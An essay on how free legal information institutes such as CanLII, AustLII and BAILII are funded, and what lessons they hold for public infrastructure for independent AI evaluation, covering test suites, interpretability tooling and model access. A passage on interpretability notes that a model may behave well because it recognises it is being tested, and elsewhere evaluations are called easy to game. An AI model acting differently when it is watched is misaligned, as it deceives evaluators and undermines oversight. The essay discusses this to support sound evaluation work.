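# Building public infrastructure for independent AI evaluation: lessons from free legal information institutes

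## What legal information institutes do and what independent AI evaluation lacks

A legal information institute (LII) is an organisation that collects law from many public sources and publishes it online for free. Peter Martin, a former dean of Cornell University's law school, and his colleague Thomas Bruce started the first one in 1992. Similar bodies now serve Australia, Canada, Britain and Ireland, southern Africa and the Pacific islands, among other places. They publish judgments, statutes and treaties, which courts and parliaments produce at public expense. Because the institutes don't charge readers, they need other sources of funding.

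Independent AI evaluation is newer than the legal information institutes. In it, people whom an AI system's developer (the company that trained it) neither employs nor controls test the system. The results are useful to legislators, customers, rival companies and the general public, but very few of them would ever pay for them. The tests still need funding, and they need it continually because the models change. The institutes have faced a similar funding problem for more than thirty years, and the best known are still running, so their history is a sensible place to look for guidance.

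### The market before free law

Law was computerised before the web, but Greenleaf (2010) recalls in *The Global Development of Free Access to Legal Information* that both government and private online services charged for access. In the United States, LexisNexis and West Publishing shared the market, an arrangement Bruce called a "duopoly" when he looked back on it in Legal Talk Network's *Legal Information Institute* (2017). According to Daniel Poulin in *Fifteen Years of Free Access to Law*, publishers said they could not charge less than a couple of hundred dollars an hour. Poulin, who ran a legal computing laboratory in Montreal, remembers wanting to prove them wrong.

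West's page numbers also strengthened its position. American lawyers usually cite a precedent by the volume and page in which West printed it, and West claimed copyright in those page breaks. A rival could publish the text of a judgment, but lawyers could not cite that version in the form courts expected, so it was of little use to them. Multinational Monitor (1994) reported that the American Association of Law Libraries had complained to the Attorney General that year that this gave one publisher "substantial control over the legal information market".

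Even the federal government could lose its supply of court opinions. *Four Years of Struggles to Free the Law* (Love, 1995) describes how the Department of Justice bought the text of opinions from West for its own database, JURIS. In October 1993, while campaigners were pressing for public access to JURIS, West announced that it would end the contract and asked for a decade of data back. The department closed the database on December 31, 1993. Love was one of the campaigners, so this is an opponent's account, but the department's dependence on West is clear enough.

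Elsewhere, people complained about cost and delay. Canadian lawyers used to buy books and keep them. Poulin writes that the move to digital media made them licensees who would have to pay forever. In England, law firms and barristers' chambers stored unpublished judgments on their own systems, and electronic publishers sold copies to subscribers. Everyone else waited for the printed reports, often for a long time, as Brooke (2015) recalls in *2005*, a reposted article from that year. Henry Brooke was an appeal judge who later chaired the trustees of the British institute.

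### How an institute works, and how the idea spread

Cornell began with very little competition and very few tools. The law school had "a lot of room to play", Bruce told The Cornell Daily Sun for *Cornell's Legal Information Institute Celebrates 20th Anniversary* (2012). LawNext's *End of an Era* (2019) reports that most lawyers used Windows, which had no web browser, so Bruce wrote one called Cello. By 1994 the site carried the United States Code (the collected federal statutes) and Supreme Court decisions.

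Two law schools in Sydney followed in 1995 with the Australasian Legal Information Institute (AustLII), which had the more ambitious aim of putting the whole country's law in one place. Graham Greenleaf, one of the founders, explained their routine in a London talk in November 1999, printed in *Free the Law* (2000).

A legal information institute first has to obtain the texts. Most Australian courts emailed their decisions to AustLII, sometimes within hours of handing them down. The decisions came in increasingly standard templates that committees had developed with AustLII's help. The offices that draft legislation sent statutes with all later amendments included. AustLII did not pay the courts for their decisions, and none refused to supply them.

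Programs then convert the files into web pages and insert a link to any section of an Act or earlier case that a judge mentions. By 1999 there were over 22 million such links, and the software inserted them again each time it rebuilt the databases with new material. A button at the top of each section of an Act brings up the cases and other provisions that refer to it.

A single search engine covers the whole collection, which at that time held more than 80 databases from nine Australian jurisdictions and some neighbouring countries. It ranks results by likely relevance, and readers can see them without a subscription or advertisements.

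Eight full-time staff and two directors could do all this only because they refused any task that needed a human editor. Greenleaf's first rule was "If we cannot automate it, leave it to the commercial publishers", who could still earn money from headnotes and commentary. AustLII also pressed the courts to number their own judgments and paragraphs, so that citations would not depend on a printed volume. Australia's superior courts agreed, which removed the kind of problem that West's page numbers had caused in America.

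Greenleaf's London audience wanted the same thing, so AustLII built them a pilot site. The British and Irish Legal Information Institute (BAILII) opened in 2000, though its database stayed in Sydney until September 2002. Early on, the official shorthand writers donated three years of transcripts, which by Brooke's account increased the site's stock of English case law more than a hundredfold overnight.

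In Canada, the legal profession took the initiative. The Federation of Law Societies of Canada joined with Poulin's laboratory, LexUM, to create the Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII) in 2000. The lawyers could have bought a private service for themselves, but they chose one that laypeople could use too. Surveys that Poulin cites found that CanLII had become Canadian lawyers' main source of primary law. With AustLII's software and help, institutes for the Pacific islands, Hong Kong, southern Africa and New Zealand opened between 2001 and 2004. Greenleaf attributes their success mainly to local partners taking over control and finding their own resources.

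### The Montreal Declaration

In October 2002 the institutes met in Montreal, formed the Free Access to Law Movement and agreed on a common statement. Eight initiatives signed it, according to Lexum's *Free Access to Law*. The *Montreal Declaration on Free Access to Law*, in its amended form, opens by stating that public legal information is "part of the common heritage of humanity" and should be accessible to everyone on a non-profit basis and free of charge. The signatories use "public legal information" to mean what public bodies produce under a duty to make law and publish it, and official material that helps to interpret it, such as law reform reports.

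In practice, signatories commit to publishing law from more than one public body and letting people read it free and anonymously. They also agree not to hinder others from obtaining the same texts at the source and publishing them, so an institute may not use its position to become another West Publishing. Signatories agree to help one another and like-minded organisations with technical advice, open standards and lobbying, to assist developing countries in particular, and to meet at least once a year.

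A meeting in Sydney in 2003 made the wording stricter by removing "where possible" before "free of charge" (Greenleaf, Chung and Mowbray, *Emerging Global Networks for Free Access to Law*, 2007). The group behind the text remained loosely organised, with new members joining by invitation and consensus. Greenleaf counted 30 members in April 2009.

Publishers made these promises. The Declaration mentions courts and governments, which hold the texts, only as bodies that "should" provide them, and it has no clause on money.

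### Four terms about money

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else and it isn't practical to exclude anyone. A judgment on an open website is an example. The same judgment behind a password is not a public good, because people can be excluded, even though reading it still uses nothing up. The institutes' databases are public goods because their operators chose to keep them open to everyone.

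Anyone can use a free legal information institute without contributing to it, which is free riding. The Australian Business Chamber, an employers' organisation, paid AustLII to publish industrial law for its members. Trade unions read the same pages and paid nothing. Greenleaf says in *Free the Law* that the Chamber did not mind, since its members could read everything that AustLII's other supporters had paid for. Free riding does harm when too many potential contributors assume somebody else will pay.

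Core funding pays for staff and running costs and is not tied to a particular project. Brooke writes that BAILII's trustees had to raise it every year, and that without it nobody would have been there to load the next day's judgments. Project funding pays for a defined piece of work over a fixed time. *C.U. Research Tool to Expand Services* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2001) reports that Cornell's institute received a grant for a set of improvements to its website. At the time, the institute was writing software to show part of the United States Code as it had stood at an earlier date. A project grant can pay for writing such software, but somebody must maintain it after the grant runs out, and that is a core cost.

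### How evaluators test an AI model

An evaluation begins with a question about a model's behaviour. Some questions concern capability, such as whether the model can find a flaw in a program or do a day's office work on a computer without supervision. Others concern safety. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published by Anthropic, itself a leading AI developer, defines a safety evaluation as one that measures how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm and how severe the harm would be. One of the paper's examples is a user who innocently asks for the right dose of a drug, where a wrong answer could injure someone.

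Suppose an evaluator takes up that example and writes 500 questions about doses. She decides in advance what counts as an acceptable answer. A program sends each question to the model and stores the reply. A pharmacist marks the replies, or a second model marks them and a pharmacist checks a sample. If 40 replies are unacceptable, the failure rate is 8%.

The number is less reliable than it looks. Suppose the developer's next model fails on 30 of 500 questions, or 6%. If we treat all the replies as independent, the difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.6, so chance could easily have produced it. The questions may also be unlike those that real patients ask. And if they were in the new model's training data, it may have memorised the answers and be no safer in general. Evaluators guard against memorisation with held-out items, which are test tasks they keep secret.

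Anthropic uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release it with, and what the next round of safety training should address. When the company calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. It concedes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game.

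Developers test their own models and know them best, but they also choose the tests, decide which results to publish and earn money if the models go on sale. Even honest developers tend to miss problems they did not think of, so companies have brought in outside researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how these researchers look for safety loopholes that staff overlooked. Outsiders can also tell the public things it would not otherwise learn. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, reported on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its own models, and the report set off calls for regulation.

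The outside evaluators include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR, university groups that design and publish tests, and commercial firms such as Artificial Analysis, which compares models for buyers. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, so demand for evaluators' work may soon grow. But it is unclear whether the field is ready. Huo (2026) finds in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions remain open about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

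### What outside evaluators need

An outside evaluator first needs an evaluation suite, which is a maintained set of test tasks together with the software that runs and scores them. Many people can use the same suite, just as they can use the same legal database. But while a database can keep a 1996 judgment unchanged, someone has to keep writing new tasks for an evaluation suite, because after two years every new model may pass the old ones, or their answers may have leaked into the training material.

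An evaluator may not be able to tell from a model's answers alone whether it behaved well because it is safe or because it recognised a test. Researchers therefore examine the computation that produces the answers, a long series of arithmetical steps governed by billions of stored numbers called weights. Interpretability tooling is the software and computers for examining those steps. It lets a researcher record the intermediate values, look for patterns that go with a particular idea (such as "this is a test"), then suppress a pattern and see whether the answer changes. This cannot be done through an ordinary chat window, because the researcher needs the weights and machines large enough to run them.

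Model access is what an evaluator is allowed to see and do with a model. With the least access, she can send it questions, like any customer. With more, she can test unreleased versions, inspect the weights or read the training records. Some developers publish their weights, but the makers of the most capable models keep theirs private. Access can also include talking to the developer's staff. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR.

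Access is of little use without the suites and the tooling, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. But it is the one thing evaluators need that they cannot produce themselves. AustLII got its raw material from courts, which have a duty to make their decisions public and had no reason to withhold them. A company that owns a model has no such general duty, and it has trade secrets to protect. When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would admit "embedded assessors" from four outside organisations, the company itself decided which systems they could see and which employees they could approach freely. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen over time.

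## Deciding which parts of AI evaluation can be shared as law is

Anyone who founds a public institution for AI evaluation has to decide first what it will provide. It could offer evaluation suites, interpretability tooling, model access or some mixture, and the legal information institutes are a useful guide only where the thing on offer behaves like law. The argument for copying them has six premises:

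1. Many people find the resource useful.
2. One person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else.
3. Somebody has a duty to supply the raw material.
4. The resource keeps its value after publication.
5. Copying it costs almost nothing.
6. Some group of professionals needs it enough to pay.

Where all six premises hold, one organisation can collect the material, put it online for everybody and ask the professionals to cover the cost. If a premise is false, the plan can still work, but the institution has to pay for a substitute for whatever is missing.

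Nobody appears to have published a proposal that models AI evaluation on the legal information institutes, so this comparison is new and has not yet been tested by critics. In the nearest proposal, a paper accepted in October 2025, Zhang, Tsang and colleagues argue for public testing of the AI products that companies sell to lawyers. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), one candidate to run such tests is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that already tests facial recognition. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) draw their models from finance, education, public health and science.

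Each cell below gives a verdict on one premise and the reason for it.

| Premise | Evaluation suites | Interpretability tooling | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people find it useful | Yes. Regulators, buyers and researchers can all use the same tests. | Partly. Few people can operate the tools, though many could use the findings. | Yes, indirectly. The public gains when outsiders examine a model. |
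| One person's use leaves as much for others | Partly. Two evaluators can run the same tasks at once, but each run risks exposing secret ones. | Software yes, computers no. Two researchers cannot use the same hour on the same machine. | No. Secure facilities and the developer's staff can serve only so many visitors. |
| Somebody has a duty to supply the raw material | No. The institution has to pay experts to write tasks. | No. Some developers publish their weights, but by choice. | Rarely. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028. |
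| It keeps its value after publication | No. Models can learn the published answers. | Yes, with upkeep. Publication does not spoil code, but new models may need new code. | Not for long. Findings about one version may not hold for the next. |
| Copying costs almost nothing | Files yes, runs no. Every run uses paid computing. | Code yes, runs no. Large models need expensive machines. | No. Each evaluator needs permission and security checks. |
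| Professionals need it enough to pay | Possibly. Auditors may need shared tests once laws require audits. | Doubtful. Many likely users are researchers who depend on grants. | Possibly. Auditors cannot work without it, but there are few of them. |

### The state's duty to supply law

Law differs most sharply from AI in the duty to supply the raw material. Poulin argues that because states have long presumed that their citizens know the law, they ought to make it as easy to find as they can. He adds that only a government can do some of the work, which includes collecting and preserving the texts and issuing an official version of each statute. In some countries, governments had not published their official gazettes for years and courts kept no records, so institutes lacked material to publish.

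Even where governments kept the texts, other people could not always republish them. In Canada the Crown (the federal or provincial government) held copyright in statutes and judgments. Scassa's survey *The Best Things in Law Are Free?*, written in 2000, explains that this copyright never expired and that the United States had no equivalent. British Columbia, for example, let people make a single copy of an Act for personal or legal use but forbade them to distribute copies without a licence. Commercial publishers could buy licences and add the cost to their prices, as Poulin points out, but free publishers could not recover the cost this way. Many governments also expected the Queen's printer, the office that publishes legislation, to earn back its costs from sales.

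Canada's federal government relented at the end of 1996 and issued a one-sentence order, reprinted in Poulin's *Free Access to Law in Canada* (2012). The order lets anyone reproduce federal statutes and federal court decisions without paying or asking permission, provided they take care over accuracy and do not present the copy as official. Poulin's laboratory had campaigned for this, and many civil servants agreed with it. Poulin thinks ministers also disliked the prospect that all the law on the internet would be American.

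The order removed the obstacle but left the copyright in place. It covered only federal law, the government could revoke it, and in late 2000 Scassa found no province that had issued a comparable one. Campaigners had to win over the courts separately. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in 1993 to let Poulin's laboratory publish its judgments, but Poulin says permission from all the other courts took ten years. Some courts had been giving publishers their judgments in exchange for free use of the publishers' databases, and they worried about hurting businesses so useful to them.

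In Quebec, a public corporation called SOQUIJ collected and sold the province's judgments and had a virtual monopoly. A publisher sued and won because the Court of Appeal held that the legislature had recognised a fundamental public obligation to make case law known, which the court could enforce. SOQUIJ began supplying its competitors in 2001.

### Models as private property

AI developers own their models and have no comparable duty. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outsiders can test the most capable models only with the goodwill of a few companies. Those companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public hears.

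An advocate of open evaluation might reply that law was also hard to obtain until policy changed. In 1999, six years after Poulin's laboratory began, only about a dozen of Canada's 40 courts published their decisions for free. Legislators have now started to act on AI. An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit for catastrophic risks every year from 2028, and a bill before Congress would require an assessment every six months. California has set up a scheme to approve evaluators, although developers don't have to use them. The EU's Digital Services Act also offers a precedent for making private companies open up to outsiders. It lets researchers request data from online platforms if they show that the request is necessary for their research and proportionate to it.

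The reply is about half right. These laws can make a company admit an approved examiner, so access need not depend on the company's goodwill. They do not open the model to everyone the way the Canadian order opened the statutes, and a legislature seems unlikely to go that far. Governments write laws whether or not anyone buys copies. W. T. Stanbury, quoted by Scassa, argued that raising the government's income from its copyright would not lead to more work of this kind. But a company trains a model to sell the use of it, and would have much less reason to train the next one if it had to give the model away.

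Even limited access requires many safeguards that Canada did not need when it let people copy the Income Tax Act. Kalkar and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate worries about security and trade secrets. They propose security checks on evaluators, confidentiality agreements, controlled environments that restrict copying, and an arbitrator who makes the final decision on disputed requests.

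Suites and tooling have a milder form of the same difficulty. Courts produce judgments as part of their ordinary work, but no public body produces test tasks that way, so an institution has to commission them. Interpretability researchers can study models whose weights are public, but developers who publish weights can stop doing so with their next model.

### What each use costs

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a good evaluation suite as a public good and uses a small economic model to explain why private producers will invest too little in one. A producer that captures a fraction α of the suite's value to society will keep improving it only while α times the extra value exceeds the extra cost. If α were 0.2, to pick an illustrative number, another $1,000 of expert time would have to be worth more than $5,000 to society before the producer would pay for it. Plenty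 of worthwhile work therefore never happens. This is a stronger reason for public money than the institutes ever had, because courts would have written their judgments anyway.

Sharing a test suite can also damage it, because a task loses value once developers have seen it, whereas a judgment stays just as useful however many people read it. Esposito and Zhang would keep the live tasks secret and publish the procedures around them. An evaluation institute run this way would withhold its primary material, while legal information institutes exist to publish theirs for free. Greenleaf notes that many legal institutes do keep search engines out of their case law, often to protect the privacy of people in the judgments, but anyone can still read the judgments on the institutes' own sites.

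Unlike free legal databases, evaluation suites cost money to use as well as to build. Greenleaf described the web as close to a "no cost" way for publishers to distribute law, and summed up the institutes' finances as "free to use, but not free to build". The expensive evaluation suites test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with many steps, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what it cost, as of June 2026, to run three frontier models through five such suites once. A single pass cost between $64 and $2,270. The paper's method stops a run as soon as its outcome is predictable, which saved between 13% and 26% of the steps on three suites. Evaluators still have to pay again for every new model.

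Larger evaluations cost far more. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), testing nine models on nine suites for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000. Running every test eight times to measure the agents' consistency would cost about $320,000.

A free copy of a test suite is not enough to make its owner an evaluator. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. In one 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across the cases, groups that designed tests without controlling the computers, funding and model access never achieved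 more than partial independence. Twelve projects is a small sample, and the study relied on published documents, but the contrast with law is still clear. Anyone can read a judgment on AustLII's website without needing computing credits that a provider may later withdraw.

Evaluation results are easier to share than the means of producing them. If twenty groups each pay $800 to run the same suite on the same model, they spend $16,000 between them to learn roughly the same thing. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes this kind of waste. Most evaluators report a single score, so a university, an auditor and a journalist may all pay for tests that the developer has already run. If the first group published a full record of what the model did at each step, in a standard format, the others could study that and spend their money on something new.

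These records resemble judgments more closely than anything else in AI evaluation does, as they are easy to copy and remain just as useful after people read them. However, they go out of date, because each describes one version of a model, which its developer may since have withdrawn. Records also contain the test tasks, so an institution that wants to keep a task secret must withhold the record until it retires the task.

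Interpretability software is nearly as easy to share. Anyone can copy the code, and it does not matter who has seen it. Maintaining it is harder. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), which is about open-source AI in general, warns researchers not to "conflate open source with public good" and calls for public institutions to sustain the systems. Greenleaf saw a similar problem in law, where free databases built with development aid were often hard to keep up to date once the aid ended.

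### Who needs it enough to pay

Canadian lawyers were already spending a lot on legal information, and a free service could reduce that. Poulin cites a study estimating that legal information costs in Ontario rose 23% between 1995 and 1998. In a 2008 survey of more than 2,000 lawyers, 71% said that CanLII had cut their spending. Lawyers also belonged to law societies, which could collect a contribution from every member.

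AI evaluators are not yet a profession of that kind. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified people that overlaps heavily with the developers' staff and contractors. California will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, so one state will have a list of them. If auditing becomes compulsory elsewhere, auditors may need shared tests the way lawyers need statutes.

The companies that use AI are a much larger group. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said that their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations would benefit from knowing how well the products work, but they do not depend on evaluations in the way that a lawyer depends on statutes to practise. A company can use an AI model for years without reading an evaluation of it, and may notice the lack only when something goes wrong.

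A founder should therefore offer the three resources on different terms. The institution can publish software free online, along with records of past tests once their tasks no longer need to be secret. It would have to keep its live tasks secret and run the tests itself, which is closer to NIST's work on facial recognition than to AustLII's on statutes. It cannot provide access to private models on its own. It can negotiate with developers or press for laws that compel them to grant access, but until one of those efforts succeeds, it should promise its funders only the work it can do with published weights and an ordinary customer's account.

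## Paying for a free legal database: levies, contributions and donations

A founder who has decided what to offer needs recurring funding. CanLII, AustLII and BAILII do similar work but fund it differently. Canadian lawyers fund CanLII through a levy, which is a compulsory charge on every member of a group. AustLII asks organisations that use its databases, or publish through them, for voluntary contributions. BAILII relies on donations.

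| | CanLII | AustLII | BAILII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Lawyers and Quebec notaries, through their law societies | Governments, universities, courts, law firms and individuals | Donors |
| Yearly income | Roughly C$5.7 million in 2024 (an estimate) | About A$2.1 million in 2024 | £156,272 in 2024 |
| Who can reduce it | The Federation of Law Societies, once a year | Each contributor | Each donor |
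| Strings attached | Lawyers' needs come first | Many contributions support one state's law or one tool | None on the 2024 income |
| Recent news | British Columbia raised its charge by a quarter for 2026 | The largest contributor may have cut its payment by 97% | Trustees warned that reserves could run out |

### Why Canadian lawyers agreed to a levy

By the late 1990s, Canada's law societies, which license lawyers, were worried about the rising price of legal information. Poulin recalls that in 1993 a single Supreme Court judgment could easily cost more than C$100 from a commercial database. Legal publishers were also consolidating, with Thomson, later the owner of Westlaw, buying the Canadian publisher Carswell in 1987 and Carswell buying the Quebec publisher Yvon Blais in 1996.

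A lawsuit made the law societies' dependence harder to ignore. In 1993 the main legal publishers sued the Law Society of Upper Canada, which licenses Ontario's lawyers, because its libraries copied material for members. The Supreme Court did not rule against the publishers until 2004. Poulin writes that the case added to the law societies' worries throughout the 1990s, and that many benchers (members of their governing boards) came to think something had to be done.

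In 1999 the Federation of Law Societies set up a committee to study a national online law library. Poulin and Janine Miller wrote its report. They recommended against passwords because passwords would have made the site more complicated and expensive to run, and they proposed that every member of every law society pay a yearly amount. The law societies' representatives accepted the plan in August 2000, and a pilot began within days. About five months later the Federation signed its first contract with LexUM, Poulin's laboratory.

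Poulin had a stake in the plan because his laboratory was the obvious contractor, although the report left open whether to hire it. Lawyers did come to rely on CanLII. In the 2008 survey, 39% used it at least once a week and 43% said they could do more than half of their legal research with it.

In its early years CanLII had a few dozen databases that did not go back very far, and it would have had trouble persuading lawyers to donate to it on its merits, so the law societies had to fund it first, through the levy. A new evaluation suite is also less useful at first, because a score means little until there are other models' scores to compare it with.

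### How the Canadian levy works

*The Canadian Legal Information Institute v. Her Majesty the Queen* (Lamarre, 2020), a case CanLII brought against the tax authorities, describes in detail how CanLII is funded. Each autumn, CanLII's chief executive sends the Federation a draft budget and recommends an amount per licensed legal professional. The Federation decides the total for the coming year and collects it from the 14 law societies, which charge their members. CanLII then bills the Federation every quarter. In the years at issue, 2013 to 2015, CanLII received between C$2.8 million and C$3.1 million a year.

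Law foundations sometimes give CanLII grants for particular projects, but CanLII leaves them out of its budget because it cannot count on them. Advertising would not have covered its costs either.

The dispute was about what sort of payment the levy is. CanLII had claimed back C$745,691 in sales tax on its purchases over nine quarters, or about C$331,000 a year, more than a tenth of its income. The government refused the claim, arguing that CanLII gave its service away and that the Federation's payments were discretionary, so CanLII could not have enforced them. Judge Lamarre of the Tax Court ruled for CanLII, holding that the law did not require an enforceable right to the money.

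Still, the government had a point about discretion. Lawyers must pay the levy as part of their annual practising fee, but CanLII's by-law lets the Federation set the amount "in its discretion". CanLII is protected because the people who decide on the money need the site. In a 2012 survey with about 4,000 responses, 90% of Canadian legal professionals said they used it. CanLII's 1,000 heaviest users, identified in 2014, were all providers of legal services and accounted for half of the data that users downloaded.

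Those who pay for CanLII also decide what it works on. The committee of 2000 wanted a site for both lawyers and the public, but CanLII's strategic plan for 2006 to 2009 treated the public as a secondary concern. Lawyers asked for commentary and older cases, and CanLII began to add them. The public has probably lost little by this, since anyone can read whatever the lawyers have paid for. An evaluation body funded by a levy on auditors would face similar pressure to favour the tests auditors need for their reports over those that would interest a patient or a voter.

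### What British Columbia's lawyers pay

The charge itself is small. The budget papers in the Law Society of British Columbia's *Bencher Meeting* (2025) set it at C$50 a lawyer for 2026, up from C$40. The society expected the equivalent of 15,324 lawyers paying the full fee:

15,324 × C$50 = C$766,200

The papers give the total as C$769,000, or C$50.18 per lawyer, so the society seems to have rounded the charge. It had budgeted C$605,000 in 2025, and nearly all of the increase comes from the extra C$10 per lawyer.

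The Law Society of British Columbia's *Overview of 2026 fees* attributes the increase to the additional cost of running a search tool that uses generative AI. The society pays for the tool's development separately, as a one-time project funded from its reserves. This division is sensible because British Columbia's lawyers began paying for maintenance at about the same time as they paid for development.

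Other provinces are contributing too. Law Times' *LSO's 2026 budget boosts licensee fees, backs CanLII artificial intelligence project* reports that Ontario's law society included money for the tool in its 2026 budget. When CanLII launched its AI search assistant, its president credited the financial support of the Federation and its members (Canadian Lawyer, *Canadian Legal Information Institute unveils AI-powered search assistant CanLII Search+*). CanLII also obtained a grant for a separate project that uses AI to write plain-language summaries of decisions and legislation (Law Foundation of Ontario, *Leveraging AI for understanding the law*, 2026).

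We can estimate the levy's national total from the charge per lawyer. According to Mossey's *Report for the 2024 Annual General Meeting* (2024), about C$42 of each Nunavut lawyer's fees went to CanLII in 2024, and Canada had more than 136,000 lawyers. If they all paid that much, the levy raised about C$5.7 million. At British Columbia's 2026 rate, it would raise about C$6.8 million. These estimates are rough because some lawyers pay a reduced fee, and the lawyer count excludes Quebec's 4,200 notaries and Ontario's nearly 10,600 licensed paralegals. Still, the levy has probably doubled since the years Lamarre examined, before adjusting for inflation.

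Levy income is also very steady, because it depends on the number of lawyers rather than on donors or ministers. The number of practising lawyers in British Columbia rose by between 2.2% and 3.9% every year from 2019 to 2024, and the law society projected similar growth for 2025 and 2026. With an unchanged charge per lawyer, CanLII's income from the province would have grown by the same percentages.

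A levy has a political drawback, since everybody pays whether or not they use the service. In 2025 British Columbia's benchers approved in principle a trial of fee rebates for lawyers on low incomes. The law society forecast a deficit of C$4.6 million for that year and raised the part of the fee that pays for its own operations by C$200, the first increase in six years. The same budget included CanLII's extra C$10. It probably helped that CanLII receives less than 2% of the C$2,536 practice fee, while the province's courthouse libraries receive C$222. Mossey calls the Federation's part in founding and supporting CanLII "a well-kept secret", so some lawyers may not know they are paying for it.

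CanLII used its financial security to buy its main supplier. LexUM had left the university in 2010 and become a private company, Lexum, which ran CanLII's website under contract. CanLII (2018) announced that it was acquiring the company, along with three software products that other organisations use to manage and publish documents. It said the purchase would strengthen its position and create opportunities to improve its services, but did not state the price.

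The purchase also removed the risk that an outside buyer of Lexum would gain considerable power over a site that thousands of lawyers depend on. It gave CanLII a subsidiary that has its own customers and can apply for funding meant for businesses. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists a research contribution to Lexum for a legal search engine that uses generative AI, under an agreement that ran until July 2025.

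### AustLII's many contributors

For its first decade, AustLII got most of its income from competitive grants for university research infrastructure, according to the AustLII Foundation's *Response to the 2026 NCRIS Roadmap consultation survey* (2025). Researchers associated with AustLII have won more than 30 major grants from the Australian Research Council since 1995, and succeeded with 21 of their 26 applications to one scheme for shared equipment. The grants let AustLII expand its collections and develop new technology.

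Few applicants do that well, but AustLII still could not rely on grants indefinitely. A research council has good reason to fund a new kind of legal database, but less reason to keep funding it in its twelfth year. From 2008, AustLII looked for other sources of funding. It set up a charitable company, the AustLII Foundation, which runs the service and collects donations from lawyers, businesses, governments, universities and the public.

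AustLII publishes the amounts given by nearly all its contributors, and the table in its *2025 Funding Sources* (2025) shows how varied they are. In 2024 five large law firms gave A$30,000 each, and individual barristers gave about A$1,000. Courts and tribunals paid towards publishing their own decisions. A body that insures Victoria's lawyers against negligence claims gave A$55,000 because it regards AustLII as a way of managing risk. Even a commercial legal publisher, Wolters Kluwer, gave A$72,500 towards LawCite, AustLII's tool for tracing citations between cases.

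The 2024 column adds up to A$2,141,805. Of this, A$875,000 came from the federal Attorney-General's Department:

875,000 ÷ 2,141,805 = 41%

The University of Technology Sydney, which hosts AustLII, also gives A$150,000 a year towards salaries, which the table omits from both columns. Including it makes the government department's share 38%. With or without it, the department gave more than a third of the total, and twelve times as much as the next largest contributor in the column.

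The table shows only A$25,000 from the department for 2025, but this may not be its final contribution, because the 2025 column looks incomplete. The column totals about A$1.08 million and has no entry for dozens of regular contributors, including three of the five large law firms, the Law Society of New South Wales and the Victorian Bar. They are unlikely to have all stopped contributing in the same year.

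If A$25,000 is the full amount, AustLII has lost A$850,000 a year. The College of Law, which trains lawyers, has already raised its contribution from A$25,000 in 2024 to A$250,000 in 2025, but the increase would cover only about a quarter of that loss.

The Foundation said in March 2025 that the money available to run AustLII had "substantially decreased" while users expected more of the service, and that the way it was funded had to change. The Foundation was applying for support from the national research infrastructure programme, so it had an incentive to describe its position as serious, but the contributors' table gives some support to its account.

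Many contributions are also made for a specific purpose. AustLII describes each contributor as supporting the law of a state, or one database or tool. For example, electoral researchers pay for an electoral law library, and Standards Australia pays for a way to find its standards in legislation and cases. The money may not be spent strictly on these purposes, since the same staff and computers serve the whole collection. But a contributor paying for Queensland's law may not feel responsible for replacing a server.

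AustLII refuses to charge readers or carry advertising because it considers both incompatible with free access. In its year-end appeal, AustLII (2025) told readers, "If our users don't fund us, no one else will." It received more than 450 million page requests that year, up from over 400 million in 2024, when contributors paid about half an Australian cent per request.

### BAILII's shortage of donors

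BAILII does its work on far less. BAILII's *Appeal for Funds* puts its annual budget at about £225,000, not counting replacement computers, and its staff at three people, most of them part-time. BAILII's *Report and financial statements* for 2024 show that it spent somewhat less than that:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | £112,781 | £149,725 |
| Income from charitable activities | £62,680 | nil |
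| All income | £176,546 | £156,272 |
| Costs | £195,890 | £199,632 |
| Deficit | £19,344 | £43,360 |
| Reserves at the end of the year | £131,980 | £88,620 |

Donations to BAILII rose by a third in 2024, but its total income fell because a separate stream of income disappeared. The trustees wrote in July 2025 that reserves might run out within twelve months. They planned campaigns aimed at regular users and had also identified possible cuts. Staff make up three-quarters of the costs, so there is little else to cut, and the trustees expected that losing staff would make the service worse.

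Page views rose 48%, from 100 million in 2023 to 148 million in 2024, but the extra traffic did not automatically bring in money, and income fell by 11%. Downloads rose faster than visits, so some of the new traffic may have come from programs that collect text, but visits also rose by more than half.

English lawyers seem to rely on BAILII much as Canadians rely on CanLII. All the barristers and solicitors who answered a BAILII survey in 2018 said they used it, most of them daily. If 150,000 lawyers in Britain and Ireland shared BAILII's £225,000 budget, each would pay £1.50 a year. Hardly any would object to the amount, but nobody collects such a levy. At recent exchange rates, British Columbia's lawyers alone will pay CanLII about twice as much in 2026 as BAILII spent in 2024.

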